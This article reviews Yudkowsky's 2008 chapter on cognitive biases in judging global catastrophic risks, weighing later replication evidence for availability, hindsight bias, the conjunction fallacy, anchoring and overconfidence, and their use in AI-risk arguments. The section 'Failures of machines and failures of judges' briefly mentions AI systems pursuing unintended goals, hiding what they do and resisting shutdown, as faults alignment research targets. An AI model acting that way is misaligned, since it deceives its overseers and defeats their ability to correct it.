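# Cognitive biases in judging global risks: the 2008 catalogue and its use in arguments about AI

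## What the 2008 catalogue was and whom it was about

Cognitive biases in judging global risks are systematic errors that people make when they estimate how likely a worldwide catastrophe is, or how bad it would be. Psychologists found most of these errors in experiments on smaller matters, such as word frequencies, lawsuits and student deadlines. The 2008 book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, was an early attempt to apply them to worldwide catastrophes. His companion chapter in the same book argued that people would misjudge AI in particular. Both chapters attribute part of the danger to the scientists, forecasters, officials, funders and members of the public who judge a risk.

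Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), a philosopher and an astrobiologist, edited the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, for Oxford University Press. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) noted in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*. An existential risk is worse because it could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The 1918 influenza killed 25 to 50 million people, which made it a global catastrophe, but it came nowhere near being an existential one.

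### Heuristics and biases

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the research in the early 1970s. They held that people asked for a probability seldom calculate one and instead use a heuristic, a quick mental method that usually gives a good approximate answer. One heuristic is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In English text, R is more often the third letter of a word than the first, but most people asked to compare the two say the opposite, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park".

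Most people get this wrong in the same direction, which makes it a bias, a systematic error that comes from a heuristic or a motive. Averaging many guesses tends to cancel random mistakes but not a shared bias, so adding people to a committee does not remove it.

Yudkowsky reports that offering people money commonly fails to eliminate a bias, and cites an experiment in China by Kachelmeier and Shehata that offered participants the equivalent of three months' salary. He argues that people in these experiments do not err on purpose, so telling them that humanity's survival depended on the answer would not show them how to find it.

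He also assured readers that the results were robust and that experimenters had already tried the obvious ways of eliminating them. This was before psychologists began rerunning their field's classic experiments on a large scale in the 2010s. Only some of the results held up, so the replication record of each item in the catalogue needs to be checked separately.

### How the chapter came about

Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation in Palo Alto that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His chapter reviews other people's work for readers new to the field and reports no experiments of his own.

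By 3 May 2006, before the full draft circulated, Yudkowsky had pasted one section of the catalogue into an argument on the SL4 mailing list, and Loosemore (2006) disputed it in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. On 4 June, Yudkowsky sent drafts of both chapters to several mailing lists. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) described the bias chapter as an introduction to the experimental psychology of human error, useful to anyone unfamiliar with the subject, and advised people who planned to read both chapters to start with that one. Presumably he wanted readers to know how people make errors of judgement before they read his argument about AI.

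Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied within a week in *Two draft papers* (Hanson, 2006), calling the bias chapter excellent. He was much less happy with the AI chapter, which claimed that a single isolated AI could jump from negligible to overwhelming power. In effect applying the bias chapter's advice, he objected that this central claim rested almost entirely on intuitions the author had not spelled out.

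The book came out in July 2008, with 25 authors and 22 chapters. The bias chapter is the fifth, in a group on what can distort assessments of catastrophe. The AI chapter is the fifteenth, under "risks from unintended consequences". Hardly any institution studied the danger from AI in 2008, when Yudkowsky was explaining why people neglected it. Baum was glad that the editors had included AI at all, and grouped it with nanotechnology among the "exotic" risks that lacked strong institutional support for research.

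### Destruction by mistake

Yudkowsky opens the chapter by arguing that few people want to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and meddling governments need a world in which to pursue goals such as tenure or order. He concludes that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake." Five of the book's chapters complicate this a little because they deal with hostile acts, including nuclear war and terrorism. But people who start wars seldom aim at extinction, so a war that ended humanity would still involve a miscalculation.

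If mistakes are the most likely route to disaster, it is useful to know which mistakes people make. Yudkowsky's first illustration is an invented explosive, Substance P, that would wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal hit it. The world's leading expert, who has worked on it for thirty years, estimates the threshold at around 4,000 terawatts. The expert is 99% confident that the figure is above 500 terawatts and 99% confident that it is below 80,000. Asked whether 10 terawatts could set it off, the expert says that is impossible.

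This looks like careful practice, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first major attempt to put probabilities on nuclear accidents, used the same method. Yet a person who gives a best guess first tends to set the outer limits too close to it, and people who feel 99% sure are wrong far more often than one time in a hundred. The expert in the story is honest and knows more about Substance P than anyone alive. The trouble comes in turning that knowledge into numbers. (The book has no chapter on better ways to question experts, which struck Baum as its most glaring gap in method.)

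Yudkowsky's remedy was to train people in both the relevant science and cognitive biases. He argued that a committee on a possible physics disaster must include physicists, but that someone on it should also know the danger of having an answer in mind before finishing the question. That person should also know that when an expert says "a million to one" without data or a well-confirmed model, the real odds are probably closer to 20 to 1, though he admitted this conversion was inexact. For maximum safety, the same person should be a physicist, because he doubted that a scholar of biases who could not read the equations would be able to check the work of physicists who had never heard of biases.

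### Three experts who were wrong

Yudkowsky also wanted the committee member to remember some history. He described three cases in a few lines each, but the fuller record supports different lessons.

The catalogue includes Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later built the first nuclear reactor, for replying "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard's idea that a fission chain reaction could make a weapon. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi said this because he thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. Szilard gives a different account in his *Reminiscences*, in *The Intellectual Migration*. In Szilard's account, he asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, early in 1939 to urge Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", which he then put at 10 per cent. Rabi objected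 that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

Fermi did think the chain reaction worth investigating. He had thought of it independently, had already discussed it at a private meeting in Washington, and went on to set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons it would need. Events did not refute his estimate of 10 per cent, since things with that chance happen one time in ten. According to Szilard, who was a party to the quarrel, both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing the possibility down and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They differed over what people should do about a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which is more a matter of weighing a risk than of estimating it. The story has long been used in arguments about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone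 Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restores the 10 per cent figure but still uses Fermi to show that an expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change.

Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, while Yudkowsky gives the expected yield as four to eight. He attributes the difference to a reaction in lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel, which the designers had left out of their otherwise correct calculations. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also traces the excess to the lithium fuel, but the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says the exact reason for the miscalculation remains classified. Fallout contaminated Marshall Islanders and 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have aggravated.

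The test is a less clear example of overconfidence than it seems. Beforehand, the Los Alamos designers had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which they did not expect but wanted safety planners to allow for. Their best guess was badly wrong, but the yield stayed within their upper limit, an assurance the expert on Substance P could not give. Even at the expected yield, the cloud would have been big enough to drop fallout on inhabited atolls.

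Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, fits the lesson best. He treated the Earth as a ball that began molten and has cooled ever since by conduction through solid rock. The cold outer layer of such a ball thickens with time, and the temperature gradient near the surface falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the age. One can therefore calculate the age from the gradient measured in a mine, with half the gradient meaning four times the age. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) gives his first result as 24 to 400 million years, which he later cut to about 20 million. He separately calculated that the Sun could have shone for at most 100 million years, and the agreement surely strengthened his confidence, although the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

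Kelvin's mistake was to assume that the Earth's interior was rigid. His arithmetic was fine, and the same calculation with modern measurements still gives 24 to 96 million years. Adding radioactive heat, which he did not know about, barely changes the result, so the popular explanation for his error is wrong. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if the rock below a thin solid lid can flow, it keeps carrying heat upwards and the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep. With a lid 50 kilometres thick, the measurements fit any age up to two or three billion years. Perry himself had long told friends that it was hopeless to expect an error in calculation from Lord Kelvin, and when he published his argument in *Nature*, the scientific establishment paid little attention.

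Perry found the flaw because he understood heat, and general advice about overconfidence would not have led him to it. That supports Yudkowsky's wish for one person to have both kinds of expertise, and it suggests that knowledge of biases is the less important of the two. Arguing from famous blunders is also weak because anyone can pick them out afterwards, and they don't show how often experts of Kelvin's standing turn out to be right.

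Yudkowsky counted himself among the bad judges. He had once given a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. In the chapter he called this estimate "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

### The ten topics

The chapter takes up its subjects in this order:

1. Availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.
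2. Hindsight bias: people who know an outcome believe it was more predictable than it was.
3. Black Swans: people fail to prepare for rare, enormous events that lie outside past experience.
4. The conjunction fallacy: people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.
5. Confirmation bias: people look for evidence that fits what they already believe, and in its disconfirmation form examine unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones.
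6. Anchoring, adjustment and contamination: an irrelevant number or story pulls people's estimates towards it.
7. The affect heuristic: people let a general good or bad feeling about a thing decide how risky they think it is.
8. Scope neglect: people value a benefit or harm almost the same whatever its size.
9. Calibration and overconfidence: people are right less often than their stated confidence implies.
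10. Bystander apathy: people in a group are slower to act in an emergency than people alone.

The catalogue mixes different kinds of entries. Black Swans are as much a kind of event as a kind of error, and bystander apathy comes from social psychology rather than the heuristics and biases programme. Yudkowsky also conceded that no experimental literature yet existed on how people think about existential risks, so applying findings about polluted lakes or late theses to the end of humanity is always an extrapolation.

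### Failures of machines and failures of judges

The ten topics on the list concern human judgment, not machines, and would be the same if the threat were an asteroid or an engineered virus. The remedies are changes in how people estimate, argue and choose their committees. A catalogue of ways an AI system can go wrong would have entries such as pursuing a goal its makers never intended, hiding what it is doing, or resisting attempts to switch it off. Researchers look for those faults in the system and try to remove them there. This work, which aims to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, is now called alignment. In 2008 Yudkowsky called the aim "Friendly AI".

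If every official who feels calm about AI feels calm for bad reasons, their calm is poor evidence of safety, but AI may still be safe. The errors can also push people towards alarm, since the conjunction fallacy can make a vivid, detailed story of doom, as well as a detailed reassurance, seem more probable than it is.

Yudkowsky nevertheless closely connected cognitive biases and AI risk. His companion chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), is largely about what a powerful AI might do. But Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft with a strong claim about the people evaluating AI, writing that by far its greatest danger is that "people conclude too early that they understand it." This leaves open whether these biases lead people to underestimate the danger from AI, and whether later pessimists, including Yudkowsky, continued to say that they do.

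## Errors in estimating how likely a catastrophe is

Five of the errors in the 2008 catalogue affect how probable a disaster seems: availability, hindsight bias, the conjunction fallacy, anchoring and overconfidence. Black Swans belong with them because Yudkowsky attributes people's failure to prepare for them to availability and hindsight bias. The later evidence is more mixed than he suggested in his companion chapter on AI, where he called cognitive biases "settled science". Anchoring and overconfidence seem well supported, at least in outline. The best-known study of how people misjudge causes of death has mostly failed to replicate, and results on hindsight bias and the conjunction fallacy vary between experiments.

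### Availability

In the experiment with the letter R, Tversky and Kahneman also asked the 152 participants about the consonants K, L, N and V. All five letters are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, but for each one, most participants thought the reverse. The median estimate was that each letter appears first twice as often as third.

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, examined a criticism of this choice of letters. Twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common in first place, so a person who knew only that consonants usually come first would do badly on these five and well on most of the others. They tested a wider set of letters, including vowels, on German speakers and compared first place with second. They also measured availability directly by asking one group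 of students to write down as many words as they could in ten seconds and timing another group as they came up with a single word.

Whichever letter the students were given, words beginning with it came to mind at least as easily as words with it in second place. This was true even of C, although in German, C is about nine times as common in second place as in first. If the students had judged by ease, they should have favoured first place for every letter, but they didn't. Their estimates mostly followed the true proportions, but were too high when the true figure was low and too low when it was high.

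The original result is easy to reproduce. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2016 repeat by Ebersole and colleagues with about 2,900 participants. They leaned towards first place by half a standard deviation. But getting the same answers does not show why people give them. In related experiments, researchers tried to show that the feeling of ease sways people's judgments. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), publication bias, which means publishing successes and shelving failures, can fully explain the 200 significant results in that literature.

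In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published a study in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Yudkowsky reports that people greatly overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which kills about 16 times as many, and they ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated with the papers' selective reporting at .85 and .89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

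Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, questioned the usual conclusion that the news distorts people's sense of risk. The original team had never tested statistically whether people misjudge dramatic deaths differently from quiet ones. Pachur ran that test and added the only two later studies that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates, one German and one Swiss. The media heavily over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated those deaths only in the American study. (In the United States, homicide was 23% rarer than suicide, but newspapers reported it 9.6 times as often.) Across the three studies, the evidence favoured no difference in how people misjudged dramatic and quiet deaths. The number of cases people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates. The samples were small, between 45 and 85 people, but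 most of the further data sets Pachur found, which had estimates without media counts, also favoured no difference between dramatic and quiet deaths.

Part of the 1978 result still stands, which is that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Pachur's analysis does not count against this pattern, because he worked with rankings, and the pattern does not change how causes are ranked. But the pattern may have little to do with availability, since Sedlmeier and colleagues found the same one in estimates of how often letters occur, which newspapers could not have influenced.

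Yudkowsky uses floods to reason from small risks to large ones. People refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and flood-plain managers seem to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they need to worry about. Dams and levees make floods rarer, which creates a false sense of security, and the floods that still happen are so much more destructive that average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced one. His editor, Cirkovic, pointed out to him that the closest event may have been the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which perhaps left only a few thousand people alive, long before writing existed.

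The inference is reasonable, and the evidence for it is mixed. If people rely on cases among their own acquaintances, as Pachur found, they have no case of extinction to recall. But in the experiments on letters and deaths, people overestimated how often rare things occur, so a person asked for the yearly probability of extinction might well overestimate it too. The flood studies concern what people prepare for rather than the numbers they give in a laboratory, and someone could easily overestimate the probability of a disaster and still do nothing about it.

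### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the background. Each of four other groups also read how the conflict had supposedly ended: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All five groups then estimated how likely they would have thought each outcome beforehand. Each group that had read an outcome gave it a substantially higher probability than any other group did.

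Yudkowsky's legal example is more practical and concerns a city that builds a drawbridge and must decide whether to employ an operator through the winter, when ice or debris could dam the river. An operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%. Among students told only what the city knew at the time, 24% thought it should hire an operator. Among those also told that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to. The judge warned a third group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently, but 56% of them still found the city negligent.

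The experiment was too small to support Yudkowsky's conclusion that judges cannot simply instruct juries out of the bias. With 76 participants in three groups, it could easily have failed to detect a warning's effect even if the warning cut verdicts against the city by twenty percentage points. The 10% threshold also made the effect of the bias look dramatic. A third of the students put the chance of a flood at either 5% or 15%, so a modest shift in their estimates was enough to reverse the verdict.

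Other researchers have mostly found a modest shift. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of .17, or about a third of a standard deviation. They also found that almanac questions, which ask for facts, can produce unusually large effects.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 people. They also repeated a companion study on how people judge the results of scientific experiments, for which FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an effect of 0.40 with 608 people. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and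 found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, had the same design and its result is reported in almost the same words, so the two may well describe the same data. The bias probably exists, but its size is very uncertain, and a reader of the 2008 chapter would expect a larger and more dependable effect.

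Yudkowsky uses hindsight bias to explain why people underrate the cost of prevention. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the O-rings, but nobody knew in advance which warning was the important one. To prevent the accident, NASA would have had to attend to every warning that seemed equally serious, which would have cost much more than fixing the one problem that stands out in hindsight.

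He also thinks hindsight makes people complacent about the future. Someone who finds the past unsurprising has little reason to doubt their forecasting methods. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the past seems free of surprises and the future is full of them. The argument is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested whether people with more hindsight bias make worse forecasts.

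### Black Swans

The idea of Black Swans comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader. To show why they catch people out, Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. On average it loses money:

0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20 a round.

An investor who has a 2% chance of a loss in each round has an even chance of going 34 rounds without one, since 0.98 to the power of 34 is about 0.50. By then the investment looks like a steady earner. Taleb gives the real example of a trader who went six years without a bad quarter, made close to $80 million and then lost $300 million in one catastrophe.

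The same thing happened on a larger scale to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates in economics among its founders. It had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its holdings would ruin it. In the financial crises of 1998 it lost $100 million a day, and on one day more than $500 million. The founders called the market conditions a "10-sigma event", meaning one ten standard deviations from the average. If market movements followed a bell curve, the chance of that would be less than one in a billion trillion, so it is far more likely that the fund's model was wrong.

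Yudkowsky follows Taleb in blaming mainly hindsight bias and availability for people's failure to prepare for unforeseen catastrophes. People who think the last catastrophe was foreseeable learn to prevent that specific one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, American regulators banned box-cutters from aeroplanes. It would have been more useful to learn to prepare for dangers that nobody had anticipated.

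This is an interpretation of history without experimental support, and Taleb himself offers a competing explanation. He observes that prevention is thankless work because its cost is easy to calculate, its success can't be proved, and historians leave it out. An official who understood the probabilities perfectly would still have good career reasons to neglect a rare disaster, so neglect alone is weak evidence of a cognitive error.

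### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known experiment in the catalogue concerns an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, clever and outspoken, studied philosophy, and as a student cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This breaks a basic rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how closely Linda resembles each description and mistake that resemblance for probability.

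Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, argued that the students answered a more sensible question than the one they were literally asked. In ordinary conversation, when someone offers the choices "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller", the second usually means "bank teller but not a feminist". On that reading, the popular answer is correct. A questioner who wanted the strict logical meaning would normally add that Linda might or might not be a feminist.

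This does not work when separate groups see separate versions, because nobody is choosing between the two. In one such experiment, one group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that would cause a flood that deadly. Loosemore suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, while the second assumed the earthquake would cause the flood and estimated only the chance of the earthquake. He said this was a guess that needed testing. He objected more to the use of the fallacy against futurists, who often offer a cluster of likely trends or several partly independent arguments and do not intend anyone to multiply their probabilities together.

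Against the conversational reading Yudkowsky has a good reply, a bet with no "and" in it. A die has four green faces and two red ones. The experimenter will roll it twenty times, and a player wins $25 if a chosen sequence turns up. Two of the three sequences on offer are:

1. Red, green, red, red, red.
2. Green, red, green, red, red, red.

The second sequence is the first with an extra green in front, so it can't appear without the first. Any five consecutive rolls match the first sequence with probability (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or about 0.8%, and any six match the second with two-thirds of that probability. Over twenty rolls, the chance of winning is about one in eight with the first sequence and one in twelve with the second. Yet 65% of 125 students playing for real money chose the second, presumably because they expected a mostly green die to produce more green.

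Loosemore's account of the flood explains why people make the error, but it is still an error, because people who overlook earthquakes when they estimate the chance of a flood give too low an estimate. His account also raises a point that Yudkowsky does not address. When one group gives a higher number to the detailed story than another gives to the general one, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and the experiment cannot show which. The detail may have inflated the second estimate, or it may have reminded people of a danger that the first group forgot.

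The same uncertainty applies to the example closest to the chapter's subject. At a congress on forecasting, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave significantly higher estimates. Business students due to fly to Bangkok showed a similar pattern, offering more for terrorism insurance that covered less of the trip: an average of $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the whole trip.

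Yudkowsky overstated the evidence in 2008 when he wrote that the conjunction fallacy had survived every experimental test meant to disprove it. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) had already reported experiments that Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed, designed together, with Mellers as referee. Hertwig thought the word "and" misled people. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, and someone who read "bank tellers and feminists" that way would be right to give it a larger number than "bank tellers". He expected the effect to disappear with the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman did not.

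Earlier researchers asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. Each participant judged only one of the key descriptions. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

| Experiment | Other descriptions to judge | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
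|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's prediction held in the second experiment but failed in the other two. The two men continued to disagree. The large replication used the conditions of the second experiment, which were the most favourable to Hertwig, and the effect appeared with both phrases. This is good evidence that the word "and" does not explain the effect in the Linda problem.

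Both teams also tried a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and asked how many people like him would be Republicans, or Republicans and artists. Mellers and colleagues found no effect for James in their first experiment. Chandrashekar and colleagues found none either, with average estimates of 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists. Asking for frequencies also helps. Most answers obey the rule when the same person estimates both numbers out of a definite group of people. The fallacy is real, but it depends on the character and the format, and an evaluator can often avoid it by picturing a thousand cases and counting how many fit each description.

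### Long chains and long lists

Yudkowsky connects the conjunction fallacy with a more general finding of Tversky and Kahneman's, that people overestimate the chance that many things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. His example has seven events. If each has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

If each has a 10% chance, the chance that none happens is again 0.9⁷, so the chance of at least one is

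1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

Most people overestimate the chance that several events, each 90% likely, will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several events, each 10% likely, will happen. Their guesses stay too close to the probability of a single event. Someone starting a company needs funding, competent staff and willing customers, and any one serious failure can end the business. Yudkowsky suggests that this bias may help explain why only 44% of new businesses survive four years.

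These calculations assume that the events are independent, though he doesn't say so. If the seven likely events always occur together or not at all, the chance of all seven is 90%. If the same is true of the seven unlikely events, the chance of at least one is 10%. Threats to civilisation are partly linked, since a major war could make a pandemic or an industrial accident more likely. The chance of at least one disaster from a list is therefore usually lower than the simple calculation suggests.

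Extinction is a disjunctive event because any one of several causes would be enough, including causes nobody has thought of. If intuition works as Tversky and Kahneman found, people who consider the dangers one at a time, and find each unlikely, will underestimate the overall risk.

Detailed reassurances can instead make people underestimate a risk. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses the danger of nanotechnological war because a UN commission will develop the technology first and keep it from spreading until a defensive shield exists, the shield will stop every accident and attack, and all this will last indefinitely. Each added condition makes the story more vivid but less probable. Five independent conditions that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all being true, yet a listener is likely to feel safer after hearing all five than after hearing one.

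Adding details to a story of disaster can make it seem more likely even when they make it less so. A war fought with Chinese nanotechnology is less probable than one fought with nanotechnology from any country, but it is easier to picture and may attract more money. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that would help in any disaster. A detail makes a conclusion less likely if the conclusion depends on it, but an extra route to the same conclusion makes it more likely. People who argue about AI disagree about which kind of detail their scenarios contain, and some critics make an AI catastrophe look improbable by splitting it into many stages.

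### Anchoring

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, a wheel of fortune stops at 15 or at 65. The experimenter asks whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is above or below that number, and then asks for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 15 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though they had watched the wheel spin and knew that the number meant nothing. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, adjust towards a plausible answer and stop too early. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

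Absurd anchors also bias estimates. When people estimated the year Einstein first visited the United States, considering 1215 or 1992 beforehand influenced their answers as much as considering the more plausible 1905 or 1939. Anchoring grows stronger when people are busy or hurried, and people influenced by it usually deny it.

Of the five errors, anchoring has held up best in later testing. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 well-known effects on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, and ten, including anchoring, replicated consistently. But FORRT's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* shows that they repeated a 1995 experiment, not the wheel experiment. The 1995 version puts the anchor in the question, for example by asking whether a quantity is more or less than a stated figure, which a sensible person might take as a hint.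 The wheel experiment rules out that explanation, so Yudkowsky needs its result to support his claim that visibly irrelevant numbers distort judgment.

He also says that anchoring persists outside the laboratory, citing a supermarket study by Brian Wansink and colleagues in which a sign saying "Limit 12 per customer" led shoppers to buy more tins of soup. In 2018 Cornell University, Wansink's employer, found that he had committed academic misconduct in his research, and journals have retracted many of his papers. This doesn't prove that the soup study is wrong, but it makes the study weak evidence, and the chapter offers no other support for the claim that anchoring persists in real-world conditions.

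### Fictional evidence

Journalists writing about AI mention *The Terminator*, and those writing about brain implants mention the Borg from *Star Trek*. Yudkowsky says they treat the film as something that has already happened once and could happen again, even though they know the stories are invented. He calls this "generalization from fictional evidence" and regards it as a mixture of anchoring and availability. Storytellers choose details that make a good scene, but every detail added to a forecast also has to come true for the forecast to be right.

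The advice is sound, since nothing that happens in a film is evidence about what machines will do, but the psychological claim behind it is a conjecture. Yudkowsky argues that if glimpsing a number can shift an estimate, two hours of film must shift it much more. However, the anchoring experiments measured shifts in numerical answers, and a film does not usually supply a number.

The Swiss study that Pachur reanalysed gives some reason to doubt this. Its participants counted the deaths they could remember from the media, including news, novels and films, and these counts did not predict their estimates of how often people die of each cause. They seem to have relied instead on deaths among people they knew. That may be harder with AI, because people have known others who fell ill but nobody who was killed by a superintelligent machine, so fiction may influence their estimates more.

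It is also unclear whether films like *The Terminator* lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk. *The Terminator* can make people fear the wrong thing, such as armed robots that hate humanity. Its familiarity can also make the whole subject seem childish, and because somebody saves the world in most such films, a catastrophe may seem less likely.

### Overconfidence

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. Up to odds of 3 to 1, people were right about as often as their odds implied. Above that, they were increasingly overconfident. Their answers were correct 73% of the time at odds of 100 to 1, 87% at 10,000 to 1, and 90% at a million to one or more, although being right 90% of the time justifies odds of only 9 to 1.

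Yudkowsky's chapter cites a study in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to give a lower and an upper limit for quantities such as yearly American egg production, with 99% confidence in each limit. The true value should have fallen outside the limits for about 20 of the 1,000 answers, but it did so for 426. After feedback and a long explanation of calibration, a new group reduced this rate from 34% to 19%, still far above the expected 2%.

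Alpert and Raiffa also varied the request. People asked for limits they were 99.9% sure of were surprised 40% of the time, compared with 47% for those asked for a "minimum" and a "maximum" and 38% for those asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values. The rate changed little, however extreme the limits were meant to be. People seem to pay little attention to the percentage and name a range that feels reasonable. If so, the 426 surprises partly measure how people respond to a request for limits.

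Later research supports this. Peter Juslin, a Swedish psychologist, and his colleagues found that people do much better when they are given a range and asked how likely it is to contain the answer than when they produce the range themselves. Don Moore, an American specialist in overconfidence, and his colleagues got wider and more accurate ranges by asking people to spread their probability over a full set of possible values. Neither method gives people more knowledge of the subject. People are still overconfident with these methods, but the 43% failure rate is specific to one way of asking the question.

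Experts are also prone to overconfidence. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and gave ranges meant to have an even chance of including the true height. None of the ranges included it. When doctors put the probability of pneumonia at about 88%, fewer than 20% of the patients had it, although a doctor who would rather treat a healthy patient than miss a sick one has a reason to estimate high. People can also be underconfident. Twenty-four academics choosing between two job offers were on average only 66% confident of which they would take, but 23 of them took the one they had thought more likely.

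The planning fallacy is overconfidence about one's own plans. Psychology students near the end of a year-long thesis predicted, on average, that they would hand it in after 33 days, or after 48 if everything went as badly as it could. They took an average of 55. In another study, only 45% of students finished a project by the date they had been 99% sure they would meet. People give the same answer when asked for a realistic forecast as when asked for a best case, apparently because they imagine the work going to plan both times.

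People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, an error called the planning fallacy. An evaluator should therefore distrust any schedule that has a safeguard ready just before the danger arrives. But the same error would lead the people building the dangerous technology to promise it too soon, so the planning fallacy alone does not show whether the safeguard or the technology will arrive first.

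### Substance P

The conversation about Substance P, an invented explosive, illustrates both anchoring and overconfidence. In Yudkowsky's explanation, the expert anchors on a best guess of 4,000 terawatts, then adjusts down to find a lower limit and up to find an upper one, stopping each time at the first value that sounds improbable. The resulting range of 500 to 80,000 terawatts is therefore too narrow for the expert's 99% confidence in each limit.

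If the expert did no better than Alpert and Raiffa's participants, and was equally likely to miss in either direction, the chance that the true threshold lies below 500 terawatts would be roughly 21%, not the 1% the expert estimated. That is probably too high for someone who has studied Substance P for thirty years, but the seven engineers' results suggest that expertise doesn't guarantee good calibration.

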